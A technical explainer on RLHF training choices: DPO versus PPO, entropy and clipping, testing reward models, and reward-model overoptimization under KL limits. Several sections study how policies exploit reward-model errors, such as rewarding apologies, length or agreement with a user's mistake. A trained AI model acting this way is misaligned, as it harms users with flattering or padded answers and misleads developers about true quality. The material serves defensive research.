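|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good, even against online DPO | Either can win |

They also argue that, when data is limited, a reward model needs fewer comparisons than DPO. The reward model only has to score finished text, whereas DPO's policy must encode at every token how promising each continuation is. In their two-token example, preferences depend on k out of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, that is about 345/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The better rate requires a method that looks for sparse solutions, which ordinary reward-model training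 does not use. In their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, reward models still outperformed DPO when there were few comparisons.

A team can test how much fresh sampling helps before it builds a PPO system. It can sample pairs from the supervised model, label them with its reward model and run DPO, then repeat the run, replacing the pairs with newly sampled ones every ten updates. If independent judges don't clearly prefer the second model, the team has little reason to expect PPO to do better.

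### Entropy loss and the clipping limits

Fresh sampling has a weakness that a fixed dataset lacks. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that when an online policy's responses become less varied, so does its training data. The policy reinforces common good answers more often than better but rarer ones, because it samples them more often, and the rarer ones then appear less and less.

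*Entropy* measures this concentration. The surprise of a token is −log π, and the entropy H is the average surprise at a given position:

H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

A distribution over two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, which drops to 0.06 if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply in all their online mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO. It fell less in the chat runs with a learned reward model, perhaps because graded scores improve gradually.

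*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that clipping also affects entropy. The upper limit lowers entropy because it mostly restricts how much more likely rare tokens can become (see the section on update size). The lower limit raises entropy because it mostly keeps rare tokens from becoming even less likely.

To isolate clipping, Park and colleagues analyse random rewards, which contain nothing to learn. For a simplified update rule, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

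ΔH ≈ c [ p (S_low − H) − q (S_high − H) ]

Here p is the probability of sampling a token below the lower limit, and S_low is the average surprise of such tokens. q and S_high are the same quantities for tokens above the upper limit, and c is a positive constant. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each. Then H is 0.39, while each rare token has a surprise of 3.0. If the tokens beyond the limits are mostly rare, both differences are positive, so the lower limit adds entropy and the upper limit removes it.

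The argument holds only if the policy usually has one dominant token. In a 3-billion-parameter model, 78% of positions had a token with a probability of at least 0.9 before training, and 92% did after 360 steps. In a single update with the usual optimizer and real mathematics rewards, the upper limit affected entropy two to three times as much as the lower limit. Equal limits of 0.2 therefore reduce entropy on balance. A verifiable reward reduces it further, because training suppresses wrong solutions.

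Park and colleagues removed each limit in turn while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The scores are averages over four benchmarks and three runs:

| Clipping | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper limit left average accuracy about the same but let the policy solve more problems at least once.

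The most common remedy is milder and keeps both limits but sets the upper one further out, as in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Park and colleagues tried upper limits from 0.2 to 0.3 and lower limits from 0.1 to 0.3, and could adjust entropy almost continuously. Other methods add a KL term to the loss or extra reward for exploration. A direct entropy bonus is harder to control, and Lanchantin and colleagues could not keep entropy stable with one. All the evidence on these remedies comes from runs with verifiable or random rewards. For a preference run, it is reasonable to start with 0.2 on both sides and raise the upper limit to 0.25 or 0.3 if entropy keeps falling. Raising the limit has no effect in a run with one on-policy update per batch.

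### New solutions or more reliable old ones

If the policy concentrates on answers it already gives, training may only make existing abilities more reliable. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a problem with a success rate of p it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 95% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 47.5%, but with 256 samples per problem, the base model almost always solves both problems at least once, while the trained model solves only the first.

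*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the range of problems models could solve often narrowed during reinforcement learning, and that the trained models' solutions were already among those the base model could sample. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms performed similarly. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

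Others disagree. Park and colleagues cite four papers from 2025 in which reinforcement learning produced abilities that the base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, which orders the tasks, can do the same. The clipping results suggest that some of the narrowing comes from the settings rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But those experiments compare trained models only with one another, so they can't show that any of them solves problems the base model could not.

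Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so the base model could in principle have written every solution that training finds. But a solution it would write once in a million attempts is, in practice, new to users. The example of the 20 word choices shows how sampling can make such a solution common, provided partial progress earns reward.

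This evidence comes from mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards, so it doesn't settle what happens with human preferences. A request for a summary or a letter has many acceptable answers, and a developer may only want the model to give its best existing answers more often. Losing variety can still do harm, for example if every letter starts to sound the same.

### What to measure

Average reward is a poor guide to exploration. Across the 15 combinations of clipping limits that Park and colleagues tested, entropy was closely related to success over 32 samples but had no clear relation to average accuracy. A run should therefore track three other measures on a fixed set of prompts, using new responses from the current policy:

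- **Entropy**, averaged over all response tokens. A steep early fall is a reason to check the clipping limits.
- **Success over many samples.** With a verifiable reward, this is pass@k. With a learned reward, it can be the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses satisfies a judge not used in training.
- **Variety of outputs**, such as the number of different openings or the average similarity between responses to the same prompt. Entropy can miss a loss of variety, because a policy may keep changing its wording while it repeats the same content.

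With 100 prompts and 32 samples each, one check takes 3,200 responses, about three batches of 1,024. The supervised model needs the same check before training starts, since a low score later may only reflect how little variety that model had.

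## Testing the reward model before training against it

Testing a reward model before PPO can avoid wasting the compute of a full training run on a poor one. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy helps rule out bad reward models, but it doesn't reliably predict which of several decent ones will produce the best policy.

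### Where the errors come from

Some of the error is in the labels, because people disagree about which response is better. The first four figures in the table come from OpenAI's work on summarization and InstructGPT. The last two come from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 16,038 of these votes. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models on the same benchmark.

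| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers with one another, on summaries | 73% |
| InstructGPT's labelers with one another | 73% |
| InstructGPT's reward models with the labelers they learned from | 72% |
| InstructGPT's reward models with other labelers | 70% |
| Best reward model of 2024 with Chatbot Arena voters | 67% |
| Best language-model judge of 2026 with Chatbot Arena voters | 70% |

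When two labelers agree on 73% of pairs, a reward model's highest possible accuracy depends on how their disagreements are spread across the pairs. If each labeler has an 84% chance of siding with the majority on every pair, two labelers agree on 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of pairs, but a reward model that always picks the majority's choice matches 84% of the labels. If the labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the highest possible accuracy is 73%. InstructGPT's reward models could therefore have been close to the highest possible accuracy or about 12 points below it.

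Reward-model accuracy improves slowly with more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, raising accuracy by five points with data alone would take more than 20 times as many comparisons.

Reward models also learn to reward features that merely tend to accompany good answers. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) discusses the familiar example of length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Other biases come from labelers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that labelers may choose an option that only appears to match what they want.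 For instance, a labeler with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that confirms it, and a reward model trained on such choices will reward agreement with the user.

Finally, the policy may write responses unlike those in the comparisons. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on responses from a public dataset. Its accuracy was 76% on that dataset but only 59% on responses from the policy it was going to train. A reward model trained on the policy's own responses reached 66% on them. Two responses from the same policy are often close in quality, which makes them harder to rank, but PPO has to learn from those small differences.

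### Noise averages out and bias doesn't

Random labeling errors do less damage than one might expect from their number. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, a pair of responses on which people would split 88% to 12% appears to split 80% to 20%. The fitted difference between the two scores shrinks from 2 to 1.4, but the same response still scores higher.

Random errors in the scores also tend to cancel over a large batch, as sampling noise does, but only if the responses are varied. A reward model gives the same response the same wrong score every time, so the errors stop cancelling once the policy keeps repeating a few responses.

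A bias in the reward model pushes every batch in the same direction. Suppose 20% of the policy's responses contain an apology, apologies don't affect quality, and the reward model gives responses with an apology an extra 0.1 points. With a KL penalty of coefficient β, this bonus multiplies the odds of an apology in the best policy by e^(0.1/β). If β = 0.05, the odds increase by a factor of 7.4, and the share of responses with an apology rises from 20% to 65%. The bonus would hardly show up in an accuracy test, because on its own it moves the predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%.

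### Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

Two papers from 2024 seemed to disagree about whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older and fairly small language model, to answer factual questions. They tried reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, with accuracies from 44% to 77%. For each quality, a reward model of moderate accuracy produced the best policy. They attribute this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

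That result needs caution because the judges in the experiment were also reward models. Their accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, about a point above the best of the reward models under test, so they made nearly as many mistakes as the models they judged. The experiment also used only one dataset and one reward-model architecture.

Frick and colleagues used each of nine popular reward models to choose the training pairs for a DPO run on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models from Chatbot Arena users. Four of the nine runs produced a model that users rated no higher than the original, including the run that used the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters. The reward models' accuracy on human votes best predicted the final ratings, with a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when each reward model was scored near its weakest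 category, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

These runs used DPO on fixed pairs, which gives a policy much less opportunity than PPO does to find the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues say that PPO may need something different from a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between reward-model accuracy and policy performance, with similarly accurate reward models leading to different policies.

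In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed test with PPO. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four, mostly on prompts that real users wrote. They ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B, and measured the results on nine benchmarks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a DPO model from the same project averaged 60.3.

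| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with prompts like those in the PPO run | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between the benchmark score and the result of PPO is 0.72. Without the three deliberately poor reward models, which were trained on flipped labels, it falls to −0.72, because the Llama-based reward models had the highest scores but barely improved the policy. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had no visible effect on the policy.

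The Llama-based reward models did better than all the others at picking the best of 16 finished responses, a task on which success had a correlation of 0.87 with benchmark score across 113 reward models. Their problem in PPO was a mismatch with the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training, but that difference was enough to remove most of the gain from PPO. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own model family, which may be part of the reason. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy rather than download the highest-scoring model.

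Their results are a limited guide to human preferences because the main training comparisons came from GPT-4o and the benchmarks mostly measure skills such as mathematics and instruction following. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any damage from training too long.

Lai and colleagues show that two judges with nearly equal accuracy can lead to opposite results. They used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, with a language model as the judge. The judge compared each response with a reference answer, wrote an explanation and gave a reward of +1 or −1. The two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a point of each other on three accuracy benchmarks. The reward rose steadily with both, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

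RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed in their explanations. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match the reference explanation, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one illustration of this mismatch, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly picks the kinder response but gives its bulleted list as the reason. Across the judges tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of cases with both the right choice and the right reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

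Those high correlations come from a small group of related judges. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and also checked whether the judges' explanations matched them. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so nobody can check its reasons this way. But a developer can test whether its score depends on the wrong features, for example by adding bullet points to a response and scoring it again.

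Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also found that scores on existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models match individual users' preferences, reports a similarly weak link, with a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and PPO results. The correlations for two older personalized benchmarks were 0.03 and 0.14.

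### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure this by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy is likely to write to a given prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

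(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's score, and it holds even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

A small example shows the effect. The policy can give three responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
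|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| True reward r | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score s from model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Score s from model B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong, because it puts response 2 above response 3. The policy has one adjustable number per response, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the expected score for logit i is p_i(s_i − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. A small first step along this gradient raises the expected true reward at the rate

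Σ p_i² (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄)

where r̄ = 0.3 is the average true reward. The average score is 0.506 for model A and 0.49 for model B, so the rates are

A: 0.25 × 0.006 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 0.004 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.014 × 0.7 = 0.00068

B: 0.25 × 0.49 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 0.51 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.41 × 0.7 = 0.0559

True reward rises about 83 times faster under model B. But if training continues long enough without a KL penalty, model B leads the policy to response 2, which has a true reward of 0.5, while model A leads it to response 3, which has a true reward of 1.

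Nearly all the difference in speed comes from the scale of the scores. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation, 0.0066 for A and 0.491 for B, changes the rates to 0.102 and 0.114. Many PPO programs similarly standardize rewards or advantages, and the Adam optimizer has a similar effect because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

Standardization only partly solves the problem. A reward model may separate responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others, and dividing every score in the batch by the same number doesn't correct that difference. Dividing by a very small spread also magnifies errors in the scores, as it does for near-ties in GRPO. Without standardization, a small spread affects the final policy as well as the training speed if there is a KL penalty. With β = 0.05, the best policy under model A has an expected true reward of 0.35,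 compared with 0.52 under model B.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with RLOO on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a separate, stronger reward model to supply the true reward. After they put all the reward models on the same scale, the reward variance on the policy's responses was 0.63 for the model trained on those responses and 0.31 for the one trained only on the public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11 by moving the true scores closer together. Training against it raised the true reward much more slowly than training against the less accurate models.

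After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy on the public dataset was −0.51, partly because the comparison included an artificial model with perfect accuracy and low variance. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model increased true reward more than training on the true reward directly. The advantage didn't last, because true reward levelled off sooner with the learned model and could later fall.

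High variance does not guarantee a good reward model either. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, one model had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest gain in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, which fits what Malik and colleagues saw with PPO.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

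An accuracy test counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by their effect on training.

| Error in the score | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful | The policy moves towards the bad response |
| A bad but likely response gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
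| The wrong score is below the policy's average | Usually benign | The response loses probability anyway |
| The response is very unlikely | Benign for a limited time | It hardly affects the gradient |
| A mediocre but likely response scores too low | Can be beneficial | The policy moves on to better responses |

The last row follows from the same gradient as in the example. A response's logit grows at a rate of p(s − s̄), its probability times its advantage, so the logit of a likely response with a modest advantage can grow faster than that of an unlikely one with a large advantage. Suppose a bad response has reward 0 and probability 0.599, a mediocre one has reward 0.5 and probability 0.4, and the best one has reward 1 and probability 0.001. The average reward is 0.201. The best response has more than twice the advantage of the mediocre one, but the mediocre one's logit grows about 150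 times as fast. The mediocre response therefore becomes more likely, and the best one less likely. By the time the mediocre response has nearly all the probability, the gradient has almost vanished.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is unlikely enough at the start. Giving the mediocre response the lowest score removes the delay. They confirmed this in small simulations with rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest. The policy stalled on the mediocre response, but went straight to the best one when they lowered the mediocre response's score to −1.

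The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt, no KL penalty and responses that don't influence one another. In a language model, similar responses share weights, so learning a mediocre answer can also make a related, better one more likely. The result for unlikely responses is also of little use in long training runs, because the probability below which an error is certain to be harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

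To test the idea on real reward models, they changed the accuracy measure so that it ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average. Suppose the policy's average reward on a prompt is 1.2, and the reward model gives the preferred response 0.3 and the rejected one 0.6. This ranking counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the new measure, because neither response is likely to gain probability. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO, using 13 reward models for each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

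In their other application, which uses verifiable rewards, Shang and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model prompts with two formatting rules to follow. When one rule was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving a reward only for following both sometimes taught it both. In the earlier example of 20 word choices, by contrast, partial credit is the only way to reach a rare response. Shang and colleagues also found cases where partial credit helped, so its value depends on what the policy can already do.

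### A test before the full run

Public benchmarks take minutes to run and are good enough to rule out the worst reward models. The remaining tests need the actual policy, because most of the evidence above shows that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains.

1. **Score the policy's own samples.** Take the supervised model that PPO will start from and the prompts it will train on, and have people compare pairs of its responses. With 500 comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is enough to notice a drop from 76% to 59%. Have two people judge some of the pairs, to see how much of the error is disagreement. For a fixed budget, several responses to each prompt are more informative than more prompts, according to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Look at each category of prompt separately, since the weakest one may matter most.

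2. **Check the spread.** Score 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and calculate the standard deviation for each prompt. Then reword some responses without changing their meaning and score them again. If the rewording moves the scores as much as the real differences do, the reward model can't rank this policy's responses, and standardizing the scores won't help. Compare the spread with β as well. With β = 0.05, the policy needs a difference of about 0.035 points to double the odds of one response over another.

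3. **Probe known biases.** Make pairs that differ in one feature, such as padding, bullet points, an apology, a more confident tone or agreement with a user's mistake. The average change in score, divided by β, shows how strongly PPO will push towards the feature. A change of 0.1 at β = 0.05 is already too much for anything the developer doesn't want. The usual repair is to add comparisons in which the better response lacks the feature.

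4. **Run a small PPO pilot.** Use the real policy, prompts and KL coefficient, with the two or three best reward models and at least two seeds each. Have people or an independent judge compare several checkpoints with the supervised model. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. A pilot a tenth as long would take about 77, not much more than the 64 they needed for one pass of reward-model training.

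A short pilot favours reward models from which the policy learns quickly, and model B in the example would easily rank first in one. At least one pilot should therefore continue until the policy reaches the KL divergence planned for the full run. A lower β or a higher learning rate gets it there sooner but makes the pilot less like the full run.

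## Deciding how far to optimize an imperfect reward model

Passing every test before training shows only that a reward model is good enough to start with. PPO moves the policy towards higher-scoring responses, and early in a run most of these are also better. Once the policy has made most of the real improvements, more of the remaining gains in score come from responses that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls, a problem called overoptimization.

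### A reward model in place of people

Measuring true quality throughout a run would take a huge number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the same responses with the gold model, but these gold scores were not used to train the policy.

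The experiment optimized the proxy score either by PPO without a KL penalty or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge". With 100 samples, it selected a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 against the sponge's 0.23. The gold model scored the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the selection for this one improved again at 30,000 samples. The gold score averaged over many prompts, however, rose smoothly, peaked and then fell.

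Gao and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Proxy size.** Larger proxies gave a higher peak and a slower decline.
- **Data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more data helped. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.
- **Policy size.** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
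- **Method.** PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve and to overoptimize. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher gold peak.

A KL limit that works for best-of-n sampling is therefore no guide to the limit for PPO.

### A formula for the peak

With d = √KL, the gold score under PPO closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

measured from the starting policy's score. Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative α − β log d − β to zero puts the peak at

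d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. It returns to zero at log d = 2.5, a KL divergence of about 148.

| KL divergence | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.10 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its top, so stopping at half the peak's KL divergence gives up only 5% of the gain, while going to four times the peak's KL loses 39%. Under this formula, these percentages are the same for any α and β. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

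Small changes in the constants move the peak a lot. If a better reward model lowers β from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 41, and the gain there rises from 1.79 to 2.24. A KL limit copied from another team's run can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller β but about the same α, and they suggest a reason. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then, on average,

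true gain = proxy gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, true quality rises by an average of half a point for every point of proxy score. This explains why quality improves less than the score suggests, but not why it would decline. A decline requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. On this reading, α reflects ordinary noise and β reflects failures on unfamiliar text, which larger reward models reduce.

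### What later work confirmed and revised

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern, so choosing it over PPO doesn't remove the need to decide when to stop. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarization models of three sizes with DPO and two related losses, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4's preference for the summaries over human-written ones rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose constraints, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of a pass over the data. Gao's formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimized almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly did.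 Penalizing length didn't solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for the best achievable gain. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The gain is then at most about

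σ √( 2 min(K, log(pM)) )

The first limit applies because a policy close to the original can't be very selective. The second applies because comparisons on M pairs cover at most 2M responses, and the policy can't do better than choose the best relevant one. Increasing K beyond about log(pM) only adds risk. If p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by only 12% and makes 2.3 more units of KL worthwhile.

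Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, though a plain log M did nearly as well and was slightly better in two noisy settings. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of stored samples, without PPO or human raters. Since PPO uses more KL for the same gain, log(pM) can't serve as PPO's actual limit. But because log(pM) grows slowly, even a much larger set of comparisons doesn't justify a much longer run.

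### The KL penalty and early stopping

DPO's loss is derived from a formula for the best policy under the KL penalty. This policy weights each response's reference probability by e^(score/β_KL), where β_KL is the KL coefficient. It still favours responses that the reward model overrates, but less strongly when the coefficient is larger.

How far a run drifts under a given coefficient depends on how quickly the score rises with d. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on its early chat models, found that the score rose roughly in proportion to √KL. For a small change to the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the change and the KL divergence in proportion to its square, so the reward is proportional to √KL. If the score is s·d, PPO maximizes s·d − β_KL d², which gives

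d = s / (2β_KL), KL = s² / (4β_KL²)

With s = 1, the policy settles at a KL divergence of 6 for a coefficient of 0.2, 25 for 0.1 and 100 for 0.05. Halving the coefficient quadruples the KL divergence if the run lasts long enough to settle and the score stays proportional to d. Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001 subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward at the KL divergences its runs typically reached.

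An *adaptive* coefficient keeps the policy near a target KL divergence. The training program raises the coefficient when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. This makes runs with differently scaled reward models easier to compare. But the program keeps loosening the penalty until the policy reaches the target, even if quality peaked at a lower divergence.

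Gao and colleagues found that a fixed KL penalty had no advantage over early stopping. In their runs, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, whatever the penalty coefficient. The penalty made the policy settle earlier and raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. Zheng and colleagues' long runs collapsed without a penalty, which suggests that the result doesn't hold everywhere.

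Early stopping also takes less compute to tune. One run produces checkpoints at many KL divergences, while comparing coefficients takes a separate run for each. Those comparisons are also noisy. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the final reward did not rise smoothly with KL divergence as the coefficient changed. A sensible approach is to use a moderate fixed coefficient to slow the policy's drift, then choose among checkpoints based on measured quality.

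### When a KL limit fails

A KL limit relies on the policy having to move far from the reference model to reach large reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on how rare such errors are in the reference model's responses. They write the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

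Suppose a policy copies the reference model except that, once in 1,000 responses, it gives a worthless one with a score of 10,000. Its average score rises by about 10. If the reference model gives that response with probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

0.001 × log(0.001/q) − 0.001

With a heavy tail, q might be one in a million, and the KL divergence is then only 0.006. If the chance of a score above x instead falls like e^(−x), q is about e^(−10,000) and the KL divergence is about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy stays within any reasonable KL limit even though its true quality is no better than before.

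Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. Using an adaptive coefficient to target a fixed KL divergence doesn't rule out such policies. If the reward model's error is instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, quality can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

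The scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked light-tailed across tens of thousands of samples, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for adversarial text also found nothing dangerous. Using its best result 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and a gain of less than 0.03 points. This extreme failure therefore seems unlikely with such models. Ordinary overoptimization is still possible because real errors aren't independent of quality, and it occurred in the gold-model experiments.

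### Larger reward models and ensembles

Using a larger reward model as a defence takes relatively little extra memory and computation because PPO never trains it. In the earlier example, replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one of 14 billion adds 14 GB to the 252 GB of memory for the four models and 10% to the operations per token. Both increases are larger if the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, because it then has to grow too. In Anthropic's paper, larger reward models were also more robust.

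An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and treats disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used five copies that differed only in the random seed for their output layer and the order of their data. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. In this invented example, λ is 0.5:

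| Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The mean prefers the first response because one model overrates it. The other two rules prefer the second.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, and a significant part of the gain was lost. The two rules still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

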